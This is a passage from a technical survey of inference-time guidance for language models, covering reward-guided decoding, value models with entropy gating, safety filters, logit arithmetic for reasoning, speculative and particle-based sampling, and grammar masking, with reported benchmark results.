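GenARM removes the need to score candidates one at a time. An ordinary language model already returns a number for every token in the vocabulary in a single pass, so Xu and colleagues build the reward model in the same form. The reward for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that this second model, $\pi_r$, gives to its tokens:

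$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They train $\pi_r$ on pairs of responses so that the response people preferred gets the higher sum. To generate each token, they multiply the frozen model's next-token probabilities by $\pi_r$ raised to the power $1/\beta$, which takes one pass through each model. In their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter guide steered a 70-billion-parameter model.

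They also prove that this form of reward can represent any preference over complete responses. However, the finished texts generally don't follow the tilted distribution for the learned reward, because the system rescales the probabilities at every token and the product of those rescalings varies from text to text.

| Method | Source of the score | Extra work per token written |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Classifier of the finished text's attribute | Up to 200 runs of a small classifier |
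| DExperts | Difference between two language models | One pass through each |
| ARGS | Ordinary reward model on a fragment | k reward-model passes |
| Transfer Q* | Ordinary reward model on completed drafts | k completions, each with a reward |
| Controlled Decoding | Value model fitted to finished texts | k value-model passes |
| GenARM | Reward model built like a language model | One pass |

### Training a value for every prefix

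Hu and colleagues return to value models in their method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), and change how the model learns. The usual loss compares the prediction at every position with the reward for the whole response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V(y_{\le t}) - R\big)^2$$

Their aggregate loss compares only the average prediction with the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agg}} = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V(y_{\le t}) - R\Big)^2$$

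For a three-token response with a reward of 6, the usual loss pulls all three predictions towards 6. The aggregate loss is zero for predictions of 8, 7 and 3, which average 6, so the model can mark the third token as a mistake.

Hu and colleagues argue that the usual squared-error loss gives every prefix the same signal regardless of what it contributed. But that loss has the stronger justification in theory. Given enough data, its predictions converge on the average reward of the texts that continue a prefix, which is what an average-reward value model should predict. The aggregate loss has no such guarantee, because many different sets of predictions have the same average. Neither loss would recover the frozen model's own values here, since other models wrote much of the training data.

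The case for the aggregate loss is therefore empirical, and fairly good. In one test, the researchers inserted "Banana elephant purple." at different places in responses and measured how far the predicted values dropped there, in standard deviations. On one dataset with a Qwen3-1.7B value model, the usual loss gave a drop of 5.2 at the start of a response but only 1.3 in the middle. The aggregate loss gave drops of 2.1 at the start and 4.8 in the middle. The drop in the middle matters because the guide has to steer the whole response.

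They then used each kind of score to guide every token generated by two small base models. The test used 100 prompts from HEx-PHI, which contains harmful requests, and 100 from AlpacaEval, which contains everyday instructions. A separate reward model rated the responses, with higher numbers being better.

| Model and prompts | No guide | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Value model, usual loss | Value model, aggregate loss |
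|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, everyday instructions | 1.81 | -9.57 | -2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | -6.47 | -3.51 | -4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, everyday instructions | -17.96 | -18.05 | -18.72 | -12.43 | -8.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | -21.17 | -17.34 | -18.38 | -6.37 | -3.78 |

ARGS made Qwen3-1.7B safer but much worse at everyday instructions, where its score fell from 1.81 to -9.57. Transfer Q* also did worse than no guidance on AlpacaEval. Both value models improved every score.

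The comparison somewhat favours the value models because they learned from a reward model with 8 billion parameters, whereas Hu and colleagues ran ARGS and Transfer Q* themselves with reward models the same size as the models being guided. The judge also belongs to the same Skywork series as those reward models, so its scores may be biased in some of the same ways.

ARGS appears to depend heavily on its reward model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* reports that ARGS raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, from 44.1% to 51.4%. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, ARGS lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3%. ARGS was also slow. With the larger model, it took 1,455 minutes to answer 100 of these questions, longer than generating 64 complete answers to each and keeping the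 best.

### Steering some tokens and leaving the rest

SIA adds a gate that decides at each token whether to consult the guide. When the gate is closed, the model samples as usual and the value model does no work. Hu and colleagues tried opening the gate at random, only near the start of the response, according to how far back the model's attention reached, and according to entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

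$$E_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid y_{<t})$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as more tokens become plausible. Gating by entropy worked best across nearly the whole range of steering rates. Random gating did poorly, so the benefit depended on choosing the right places to steer as well as on steering less often. Steering only the opening tokens was competitive for safety when few tokens were steered, but it soon stopped improving as more were steered, and it did worse on helpfulness.

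With the entropy gate, nearly every model performed best when the guide steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. An entropy threshold of about 1.0 worked well for most models and goals. Harmful requests tended to make the models more uncertain, so the guide steered more tokens on safety tasks at the same threshold. Steering every token gave no further gain and sometimes reduced quality, particularly with stronger guidance.

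The evidence that sparse steering is sufficient is stronger than the evidence that it is better than full steering. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate responses from 1 to 10. For Qwen3-1.7B on AlpacaEval, responses averaged 6.97 with sparse steering and 6.89 with full steering. The gap was wider for Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark, at 7.69 against 7.18, but on harmful requests full steering did slightly better, at 9.56 against 9.34. Each average covers 100 responses, so most of these gaps are small enough to ignore.

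Steering only 20% of tokens cuts the guide's work to a fifth. The researchers estimate that this achieved about the same quality as choosing the best of eight complete answers, with a quarter of the computation. Sparse steering also combines well with best-of-N, because the system needs fewer drafts when the drafts are better. At matched quality, adding it made best-of-N 5.5 to 18.9 times faster on three models but roughly doubled its memory use.

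A small guide can also steer a larger model. A value model with 4 billion parameters worked on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion, often at even lower steering rates. The results still depend on the model being steered. Steered Llama-3 base models matched their post-trained versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the base models' poor fluency. More generally, Xie and colleagues note that some base models respond to a given guide much better than others.

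### Does entropy mark the decisive tokens?

A token is decisive if the available choices lead to outcomes of very different value. Entropy instead measures how unsure the model is about which token to write. If the model gives "happy", "glad" and "pleased" a third of the probability each, the entropy is about 1.1, enough to open a gate set at 1.0, though the choice hardly matters. If the model gives "Sure" 97% and "Sorry" 3% after a harmful request, the entropy is about 0.13, so the gate stays closed where guidance would matter most. Hu and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error.

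The gate probably works partly because uncertain tokens are easier to change. When two candidates are equally likely, any difference in their scores makes one more likely than the other. When the split is 97% to 3%, the weaker candidate needs a score about 3.5 higher to become equally likely at a strength of 1. Entropy may therefore show where modest guidance will have an effect, which is useful even if many of those effects are unimportant. The experiments compare gates by the quality of the finished response, so they can't separate this explanation from the claim that uncertain tokens matter most to the response.

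The only other comparison, in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, is narrower. The system inserts a token at points where the model is uncertain, using the reward model's gradient to help choose it. Measuring uncertainty by the probability of the model's top choice instead of by entropy raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 26% to 32% and lowered accuracy on both reasoning benchmarks. Entropy was therefore the better of the two measures, but the experiment didn't test whether uncertainty was the right thing to measure.

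In the same system, the gate can allow fewer insertions with little loss of protection, but only up to a point. When the system inserted tokens at a rate of 16.2% of the response's length, 25% of attacks succeeded. Cutting the rate to 9.7% raised that figure only to 26%, but cutting it to 6.3% raised it to 38%.

### Blocking only what falls below a threshold

A gate can depend on the guide's score instead of the model's uncertainty. In value-filtered decoding, Einbinder and colleagues block any token that would push their classifier's estimated chance of a safe ending below a threshold $c$. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. In the example of "Sure" and "Sorry", a good guide would block "Sure" however confident the model was.

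In practice, the model draws a batch of candidates, and the system accepts the first one that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimate. This method limits how often the guide changes the text, but the guide still has to check every token. Each check takes little computation because the guide is only a three-layer network that reads the model's hidden state.

Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on needless changes. Suppose the unguided model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, and let $V_t$ be the true probability of a safe ending after $t$ tokens. Among the responses that do end safely, they track the quantity

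$$S_t = \frac{1-V_t}{V_t}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which starts at 1 and has no tendency to drift upwards. A standard result, Ville's inequality, states that a non-negative quantity of this kind ever reaches a level $L$ with probability at most $1/L$. For $V_t$ to fall below $c$, $S_t$ has to rise above $\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$. The filter would therefore disturb at most this fraction of the safe responses:

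$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With a threshold of 0.2, the limit is 2.8% if the model is safe 90% of the time on a prompt, and 25% if it is safe only half the time. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the prompts where a filter is most needed.

The proof assumes perfect values. With a learned guide, the researchers set the threshold using a held-out set of safe responses, and the rate of needless changes stayed close to their target.

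They also added random noise to the guide's estimates to test how the filter and Controlled Decoding perform with a less reliable guide. Across three datasets and five noise levels, the filter produced a higher share of harmless responses in 14 of 15 cases. It stayed ahead, but it was not clearly less sensitive to noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's rate fell from 93.5% with no noise to 87.5% with the most noise, while Controlled Decoding's rate was 79.5% at both ends. The same Llama model labelled the guide's training data and judged the results, so these figures would not reveal any blind spots it has. Small errors that build up over a long text are a separate problem.

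### Drawing long reasoning out of a larger model

Long reasoning involves habits that have to persist over thousands of tokens, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, asked whether the DExperts formula could transfer these habits as well. Their method, ThinkLogit, uses a small model $S$ trained for long reasoning and the same model before that training, $S_0$, to guide a large model $L$:

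$$\tilde z = z^{(L)} + \alpha\,\big(z^{(S)} - z^{(S_0)}\big)$$

The difference might favour "Wait" where the large model would have continued with "Now" or "We", and the large model then has to continue from "Wait". In the main experiment, the small models had 1.5 billion parameters and the large one, Qwen2.5-32B, had 32 billion. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts at each problem. The last column uses a guide with extra training, described below.

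| Benchmark | Small reasoning model alone | Large model alone | Large model with ThinkLogit | With a further-trained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 |
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 |
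| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 |

Average accuracy rose from 35.0 with the large model alone to 42.5 with the combination, a relative gain of 21.5%. The combination beat both models on every benchmark, but on AIME 2025 it got only about one more correct answer in 240 attempts than the small model alone. The gains on science and programming are more impressive, because the small model is much weaker than the large one at both.

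In one problem about a polynomial, the small model answered 100 and the large model answered 55. With ThinkLogit, the large model flagged several of its steps as possibly wrong, changed its approach and reached the correct answer, 15. In other cases, the guided model reported contradictions that didn't exist or failed to correct a wrong assumption.

For the last column, Zhang and colleagues trained the guide on 10,000 pairs of solutions in which one model was right and the other wrong. The guide learned from some pairs to correct the large model's mistakes and from others to leave correct answers alone. The relative gain rose to 24.2%. All the pairs came from mathematics, and accuracy on programming was slightly lower than with the original guide.

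The two models can come from different families. The researchers matched each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary, then used the same Qwen guide on Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models. All three improved on MATH-500, by up to 25.9 percentage points. A 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length also improved slightly with a different small guide, from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025. On the six main benchmarks, however, ThinkLogit closed only 30% of the gap between the ordinary large model and one fully fine-tuned for reasoning.

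Longer answers alone don't explain the improvement. In an early version of the work, Zhang and colleagues made the unguided model continue by replacing its end-of-sentence token with "Wait". Its answers to AIME 2025 problems grew from about 1,100 tokens to 8,000, but accuracy fell from 8.3% to 7.1%. ThinkLogit reached 19.2% with answers of about 6,000 tokens.

Running three models one after another reduced the speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, though parallel hardware could remove most of this slowdown. The answers are also more than five times as long, so an average AIME 2025 answer would take about 13 minutes at these speeds instead of just under two. Most of that increase comes from the longer reasoning and would remain even if the guide added no delay.

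ThinkLogit is also sensitive to the strength and timing of the guidance. Accuracy on AMC 2023 fell to 36.6% at half the default strength and 41.9% at one and a half times the default, both below the 57.2% that the large model achieved without guidance. The early version also left the first 100 tokens unguided. Guiding from the first token led to repetitive text and cut accuracy on the same problems from 62.2% to 50.9%. On safety tasks, by contrast, the uncertain tokens that SIA steers cluster near the start of the response, so a delay of 100 tokens would miss many of them.

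## Choosing among candidate steps and keeping several drafts alive

Guidance can also act on whole reasoning steps, which are easier to judge than single tokens, without changing the next-token probabilities. The frozen model writes several candidates for the next step, and a guide scores them. The system then keeps either the best candidate or several of the better ones, continuing each as a separate draft.

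### What a process verifier's score means

Most of these systems take their scores from a process verifier (many papers call it a process reward model), a learned model that scores unfinished texts or single reasoning steps. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, describe two main sources of training labels. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people judge individual steps of written solutions. Later projects automated the labeling, often with rollouts, in which a model completes the solution many times from the end of a given step. A program checks the final answers, and the share of correct ones becomes the label.

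A human label records whether the step is sound, while a success rate measures how likely the model is to reach a correct answer from there, and the two can differ a lot. Expanding a huge polynomial by hand may be valid and still lead the model to a correct answer only 10% of the time, while an error that the model usually corrects two lines later may barely lower the success rate.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal score as the value of the prefix. For a mathematics problem, that is the probability that the frozen model will reach a correct answer if it continues unaided. Rollouts estimate this value directly if they come from the model being guided. Rollouts from a stronger model would make the scores too optimistic for a weaker one. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from eight rollouts will typically be off by about 18 percentage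 points. Labelling every step of a 20-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 160 completions.

### Stepwise best-of-N

The simplest algorithm keeps a single draft. The model writes k candidates for the next step from the same prefix, the verifier scores each one, and the system adds the highest-scoring candidate to the draft. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, so a whole solution is right about 11% of the time. Best-of-N with four complete solutions would include a correct one about 36% of the time. Choosing among four candidates at every step generates the same amount of text, but it fails only if all four candidates for some step are wrong, so it succeeds about 98% of the time. Both figures assume that the verifier never errs. A real verifier sometimes picks a wrong step, and the system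 can't undo that choice because it has discarded the other candidates.

A softer version samples one candidate with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the verifier's score. This usually picks the highest-scoring candidate, but not always, which gives some protection when the scores are unreliable.

### Letting a small model write the candidates

Stepwise best-of-N can be slow with a large model, because the model has to generate every candidate token by token. Computing the probabilities of the tokens in an existing text is much faster, since it takes only one pass through the network. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) therefore uses a small model to generate the candidates and the large model mostly to compute their token probabilities.

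The aim is still to sample from the large model's tilted distribution. If $p_L$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the large and small models give to a candidate step, then

$$p_L\, e^{r/\beta} = p_S\, e^{\tilde r/\beta}, \qquad \tilde r = r + \beta \log \frac{p_L}{p_S}$$

Drawing steps from the small model and choosing among them by the corrected reward $\tilde r$ therefore approximates what the large model would produce under the original reward. The system samples one of these candidates according to corrected reward and keeps it if its corrected reward is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the large model writes new candidates, and the system chooses among them by the verifier's score alone.

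In one problem, the small model rounded 233/43 to 5.5, although the answer needed more decimal places. The verifier gave this step 0.998 out of 1, but the corrected reward was only 0.148. At the setting used ($\beta = 0.05$ in the notation here), this means the large model gave the step a probability about 24 million times lower than the small model did. The large model then wrote 5.4186 instead. However, the correction sometimes rejects a correct step that the large model would have worded differently.

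Geuter and colleagues tested two pairs of models on four mathematics benchmarks (MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and GSM8K) and on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions. A 7-billion-parameter verifier supplied the scores. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The "only" columns show results for soft stepwise best-of-N, and the last column is the reported seconds per step times the number of steps per problem.

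| Small and large model | Candidates per step | Small model only | Guided Speculative Inference | Large model only | Time saved against the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 4 | 55.5 | 59.5 | 61.3 | 22% |
| | 16 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 17% |
| | 64 | 58.1 | 60.7 | 62.4 | 1% |
| | 256 | 58.7 | 60.7 | 62.5 | none (16% slower) |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B | 4 | 56.6 | 65.2 | 68.9 | 28% |
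| | 16 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.4 | 26% |
| | 64 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 22% |

The method closes much of the gap between the small and large models. It also beat reward-guided speculative decoding, an earlier method that accepts or rejects the small model's steps based only on the verifier's score. With 4 or 16 candidates, the earlier method accepted at least 95% of the small model's steps, so it performed only a little better than the small model alone.

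The headline saving of 28% is less impressive than it looks because it compares systems with the same number of candidates. With Qwen3, a single unguided answer from the large model averaged 67.5% accuracy and took about 14 seconds, while Guided Speculative Inference with four candidates averaged 65.2% and took about 15. Even with 64 candidates, it averaged only 67.0% and took 94 seconds per problem. The method did better with Qwen2.5-Math, where four candidates achieved 59.5% accuracy, compared with 58.2% for one unguided answer from the large model, and took about a second longer. The researchers gave each of the three models its own graphics processor, and they note that a smaller verifier would probably increase the savings.

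Geuter and colleagues prove that, for each step, the output distribution approaches the tilted one as the number of candidates grows. In their example, with $\beta = 1$, about 201 candidates guarantee a KL divergence of at most 0.1. But the required number grows with $e^{2/\beta}$, and at the experiments' $\beta$ of 0.05 it exceeds $10^{18}$. They advise against using the bound to choose settings, so the evidence for the method comes from its measured results.

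### A larger model's likelihoods in place of a verifier

Chegini and Feizi remove the verifier and keep only the comparison between the two models. In their Chunk-Level Guided Generation, the small model writes k candidate chunks of fixed length, usually 20 tokens. The system then appends the chunk $c$ with the highest score

$$S(c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\big(\log p_L(c) - \log p_S(c)\big)$$

where $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the chunk. This is the correction term from Guided Speculative Inference, averaged over the tokens and with no reward added. A simpler version that uses only the large model's likelihood scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower on average.

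The chunks can end mid-sentence, which would be awkward for a verifier but doesn't matter when scoring by likelihood. Chegini and Feizi fixed the chunk length because the large model gave longer reasoning steps a higher probability *per token*, so choosing among whole steps by likelihood would favour long steps even when shorter ones were better. The later words of a long step are probably easier to predict from the earlier ones.

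The following results, in percent, are for Qwen2.5-1.5B with a 32-billion-parameter scorer and 32 candidates. Best-of-N ranks complete answers by the likelihood the scorer assigns them, and majority voting takes the most common answer. The trained verifier has 72 billion parameters and guides ordinary reasoning steps.

| Benchmark | Small model alone | Majority vote | Best-of-N by likelihood | Steps chosen by verifier | Chunks chosen by likelihood | Large model alone |
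|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| MATH | 52.8 | 63.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Minerva Math | 19.1 | 26.1 | 21.3 | 32.4 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 27.5 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 50.8 | 52.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

The comparison with best-of-N is the most informative because the same large model judges the same small model's writing in both cases. On MATH, judging complete answers was no better than asking the small model once, and accuracy fell as the number of answers rose from 8 to 32. Judging every 20 tokens raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. Stepwise choice can also solve problems that independent sampling misses. When Llama-3.2-1B wrote eight separate answers to each GSM8K problem, at least one was correct on 70.5% of problems, so no method of choosing among those answers could score higher.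 Choosing among eight candidates for each chunk reached 71.3%.

The likelihood method's advantage over a trained verifier is less certain. It was largest for the Llama models, but the verifier came from the Qwen family and may have been a poor match for Llama's writing. With a stronger small model of 7 billion parameters, the verifier averaged 65.2% and the likelihood method 63.7%. The likelihood method did keep answers shorter. On GSM8K with eight candidates, reasoning averaged 173 tokens with the likelihood method and 311 with the verifier.

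In the table, the large model alone is more accurate than any of the guided systems, so a user who can run it would need some other reason to use it only for scoring. Speed is the obvious one, but Chegini and Feizi report no running times, and with 32 candidates the large model has to read 640 tokens for every 20 that the system keeps. Their tests cover only mathematics and only pairs of models from the same family.

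### Keeping several drafts

Carrying several drafts forward reduces the damage from a single misjudged step. Beam search does this by extending each of $K$ drafts in several ways, scoring all the results and keeping the best $K$. *Constrained Text Generation with Global Guidance* (2021) applies it to sentences that have to mention a given set of concepts. The method samples $K^2$ fragments at each step and keeps two beams, one of the most likely fragments and one ranked by a broader score. The broader score tends to favour fragments that cover more concepts.

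*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) ranks larger chunks by how much they raise the expected value above that of the prompt. Since every draft starts from the same prompt, this gives the same order as ranking by value alone. The paper cites earlier work in which chunk-level beam search outperformed best-of-N, but adds that the search needs an effective value function.

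Beam search maximises, so averaged values can mislead it, as they did in the earlier example with strings of 0s and 1s. Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, sample instead. They start with N empty drafts and repeat a three-part round:

1. **Extend.** The frozen model adds one step to each draft.
2. **Weight.** The guide scores each longer draft, and the system divides the new score by the score before the step.
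3. **Resample.** The system draws N drafts from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. It then resets the weights to be equal.

Here is one round with four drafts and invented scores.

| Draft | Old score | New score | Weight | Chance in each draw | Average number of copies | Copies in one possible draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 30% | 1.2 | 1 |
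| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 15% | 0.6 | 1 |

Draft A has the highest score, but C gets more copies because its score doubled. A's prefix already had a better chance of surviving the previous round because it scored 0.50, and weighting by the new score alone would count that advantage twice. The two copies of C start out identical but soon diverge because the model samples their next steps separately. Because resampling is random, there is a 24% chance that none of the four draws picks A, and a 6% chance that none picks C.

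At the end, the system can draw one draft according to the weights or return the one with the highest score. Returning the highest-scoring draft is common in mathematics, where any correct answer will do. The same round also works with hard rules such as grammars, if the system gives a weight of zero to any draft that breaks a rule.

### When the drafts become copies of one another

Each round of resampling discards some drafts and duplicates others, so after enough rounds every survivor may descend from a single early draft. Many systems therefore resample only when the weights have become uneven. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, use the standard measure, the effective sample size,

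$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

where the $W_i$ are the weights scaled to sum to one. It equals N when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single draft has everything. The four drafts above have an effective sample size of about 2.7. While the figure stays above a chosen threshold, the drafts keep their weights and multiply them by the next round's.

When resampling has copied a low-scoring draft, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also have the model write an alternative to the draft's last block of text. The system samples two short continuations of each version to estimate which version is more promising, then accepts the new block with a probability that depends on the comparison. The main experiments used 16 drafts, with blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics and science and 64 for code. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

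| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Best-of-N | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.2 |
| Particle method without repair | 71.0 | 78.7 | 32.3 |
| Particle method with repair | 79.0 | 87.8 | 38.4 |

For code, the particle methods' guide runs unit tests, while best-of-N ranks answers by the model's own likelihood, so much of the gap between them may come from better information about which programs work. The last two rows use the same guide, so comparing them shows more clearly what the repair adds, though the repair also uses extra computation. On a subset of 82 coding tasks, the plain particle method stopped improving at about 73%, while the version with repair reached 94% at around 144,000 tokens per problem. Across three models and three benchmarks, the version with repair scored highest in seven of nine cases. On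 GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, lowering the temperature did slightly better.

A particle method can work without a verifier. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, favour drafts in which the model's recent next-token predictions had low entropy. Raw entropies vary so widely that one draft could receive nearly all the weight at once, so they standardise the entropies across drafts before resampling. On hard AIME problems, this raised the chance that an answer was correct by an average of 6.1 percentage points.

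A model's confidence is a poor guide when it is high for a false assumption. For problems that the model nearly always fails, Giannone and colleagues instead give a second copy of the model a hint or an expert's marking criteria, blend its logits into the early steps, and then resample to favour drafts on which the two copies agree. On hard medical questions, this improved results by up to 26.5%, with 8 drafts instead of 32 independent answers. Because the second copy had access to criteria for a good answer, this is better evidence that steering works than that the model can answer such questions alone.

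### What theory guarantees about particle methods

Golowich and colleagues ask how many drafts a particle method needs to sample the tilted distribution accurately. They measure the error as the largest difference between the probabilities that the actual and target distributions give to any set of texts, and prove that

$$\text{error} \le \sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C_{\text{act}}\,(D+1)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of drafts, and $C_{\text{act}}$ is the action-level coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single step. $D$ measures the verifier's error as an upper bound, holding at every step, on the chi-squared divergence between the distribution of prefixes under the true values and the distribution under the verifier's scores.

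With ten steps, $C_{\text{act}} = 2$ and $D = 1$, the bound is $20/\sqrt{N}$. It is uninformative until there are more than 400 drafts, and guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes 40,000. Practical systems run far fewer, so the bound is more useful for showing how the number of drafts needed grows with the number of steps. Doubling the steps requires at most four times as many drafts, whereas selecting among finished texts can require exponentially more. The drafts can also be extended in parallel, so with enough hardware the waiting time grows only linearly with the number of steps. It grows at least quadratically for the backtracking method of Rohatgi and colleagues, which deletes and rewrites steps one after another.

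The ordinary particle method is not exact even with a perfect verifier. Golowich and colleagues prove that it can still need a number of drafts proportional to $\sqrt{H}$, whereas accepting or rejecting each step by its true value would need only one. This is because resampling makes each draft's survival depend on what the other drafts contain. They instead pick a draft at random, extend it, and accept the result with a probability proportional to its new score divided by its old one, repeating until N drafts have been accepted. The error of this method shrinks to zero as the verifier becomes perfect.

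They prove that with an imperfect verifier, a method that chooses which drafts to keep without looking at later scores cannot work for arbitrarily long texts with a fixed number of drafts. This holds even if every score is within a constant factor of the truth. The required number of drafts grows extremely slowly with the number of steps $H$, roughly as $\log H/(4 \log\log H)$, which is still below 2 at a million steps. The theorem is therefore more useful as an argument for looking ahead than as a practical limit.

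The theory was tested on Qwen3-0.6B in a setting where the true values could be calculated. The base distribution was the model's output for one prompt, and the target was its output for another, such as the same story retold as a news article. With 32 drafts, the sampling error rose with the verifier's error and with a stand-in for $C_{\text{act}}$, consistent with the bound.

Golowich and colleagues also compared the particle method with best-of-N on math problems, using a small Qwen2.5 model and a 7-billion-parameter verifier. They ran both methods 100 times on each MATH500 problem, with 32 drafts per run. The particle method was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems, and results on AIME were similar. Awkwardly, when they made the verifier's scores sharper or flatter on ten of the MATH500 problems, larger estimated verifier errors often went with higher answer accuracy.

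The researchers suspect that sharp scores remove faulty drafts more effectively but also eliminate some valid approaches. Losing a valid approach makes the distribution less faithful to the target, but a student needs only one correct proof. Ten problems are too few to establish how common this is, and the researchers measured the verifier's error on them instead of the sampling error itself. Still, guaranteeing faithful sampling is evidently slightly different from guaranteeing correct answers.

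### Denoising passes as steps

The particle round needs only a partial text, a way to extend it and a score, so it also works for diffusion language models. In these models, a step is one denoising pass, and a draft is a passage with some positions still blank. The reward can be any program that returns a number, because the method doesn't use its gradient.

A passage full of blanks is harder to score than an opening paragraph. In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) have the model guess all the missing tokens at once, several times. They average the exponentiated rewards of these guesses to estimate the draft's value. The guesses are crude in the early passes, when most of the text is missing.

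The nested method also improves the extension step. For each draft, it generates several possible results of the next pass and chooses among them by weight. Their average weight counts towards the draft's chance of being copied. A "fully adapted" version evaluates possible next results before choosing which drafts to copy, so two copies of a good draft can continue differently from the start.

The researchers steered a small diffusion model towards toxic text, which is a demanding test because the model almost never writes such text on its own. The results below give the share of toxic outputs with four drafts, 50 passes and continuations of 100 tokens.

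| Method | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.3% |
| Best-of-N | 2.2% |
| Ordinary particle method | 25% |
| Nested particle method | 39% |
| Fully adapted nested method | 40% |

The comparison gives each method the same number of passes through the diffusion model but doesn't count the compute used for scoring, and the nested methods score many more guesses. The number of drafts mattered most. Doubling it from four to eight raised the ordinary particle method from 25% to 57%. The task was harder with longer text. With eight drafts and a reward that covered 300 tokens, the ordinary and nested methods reached only 29% and 30%, while the fully adapted version reached 47%.

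Some of the measured success was specific to the classifier that did the steering. With eight drafts, that classifier labelled 70% of the nested method's outputs toxic, but a separate one labelled only 56% toxic. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues also found that an earlier tutorial's version of the nested method wrongly weighted drafts by the new score without dividing by the old one. In their tests, the estimated reward rose from pass to pass with the correct weights but not with the tutorial's.

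Some generators combine both kinds of step by writing a sequence chunk by chunk and refining each chunk over several denoising passes. *LatticeSMC* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed amount of computation in this setting. It counts one unit for each draft at each pass, so eight drafts of ten chunks, with twelve passes per chunk, would use 960 units. The paper evaluates both sampling from the tilted distribution and searching for the highest reward, since a system may need either.

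## Rules that must hold exactly

A JSON parser rejects a file with one missing bracket, so guidance that only makes a valid file more likely isn't enough. The target for such a rule is the model's own distribution conditioned on the output obeying the rule. Most systems approximate this target by masking tokens that would break the rule. Masking keeps the text valid but can badly distort the relative probabilities of valid texts.

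### How masking works

Before the model generates each token, a mask sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. A separate program reads the prefix and determines which tokens to forbid. For simple patterns such as dates, this program can be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state with each character. JSON allows brackets inside brackets to any depth, so it needs a parser that tracks which ones are still open. The parser follows a grammar, a set of rules for building valid texts out of parts, so the method is usually called grammar-constrained decoding.

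Suppose the output has to be a JSON object with a single field, "age", that holds a whole number, and the model has just written the digit 4. The next token can be another digit, a space or the closing bracket. The mask removes everything else, and the system rescales what is left:

$$q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, m(y_{\le t})}{Z_t}$$

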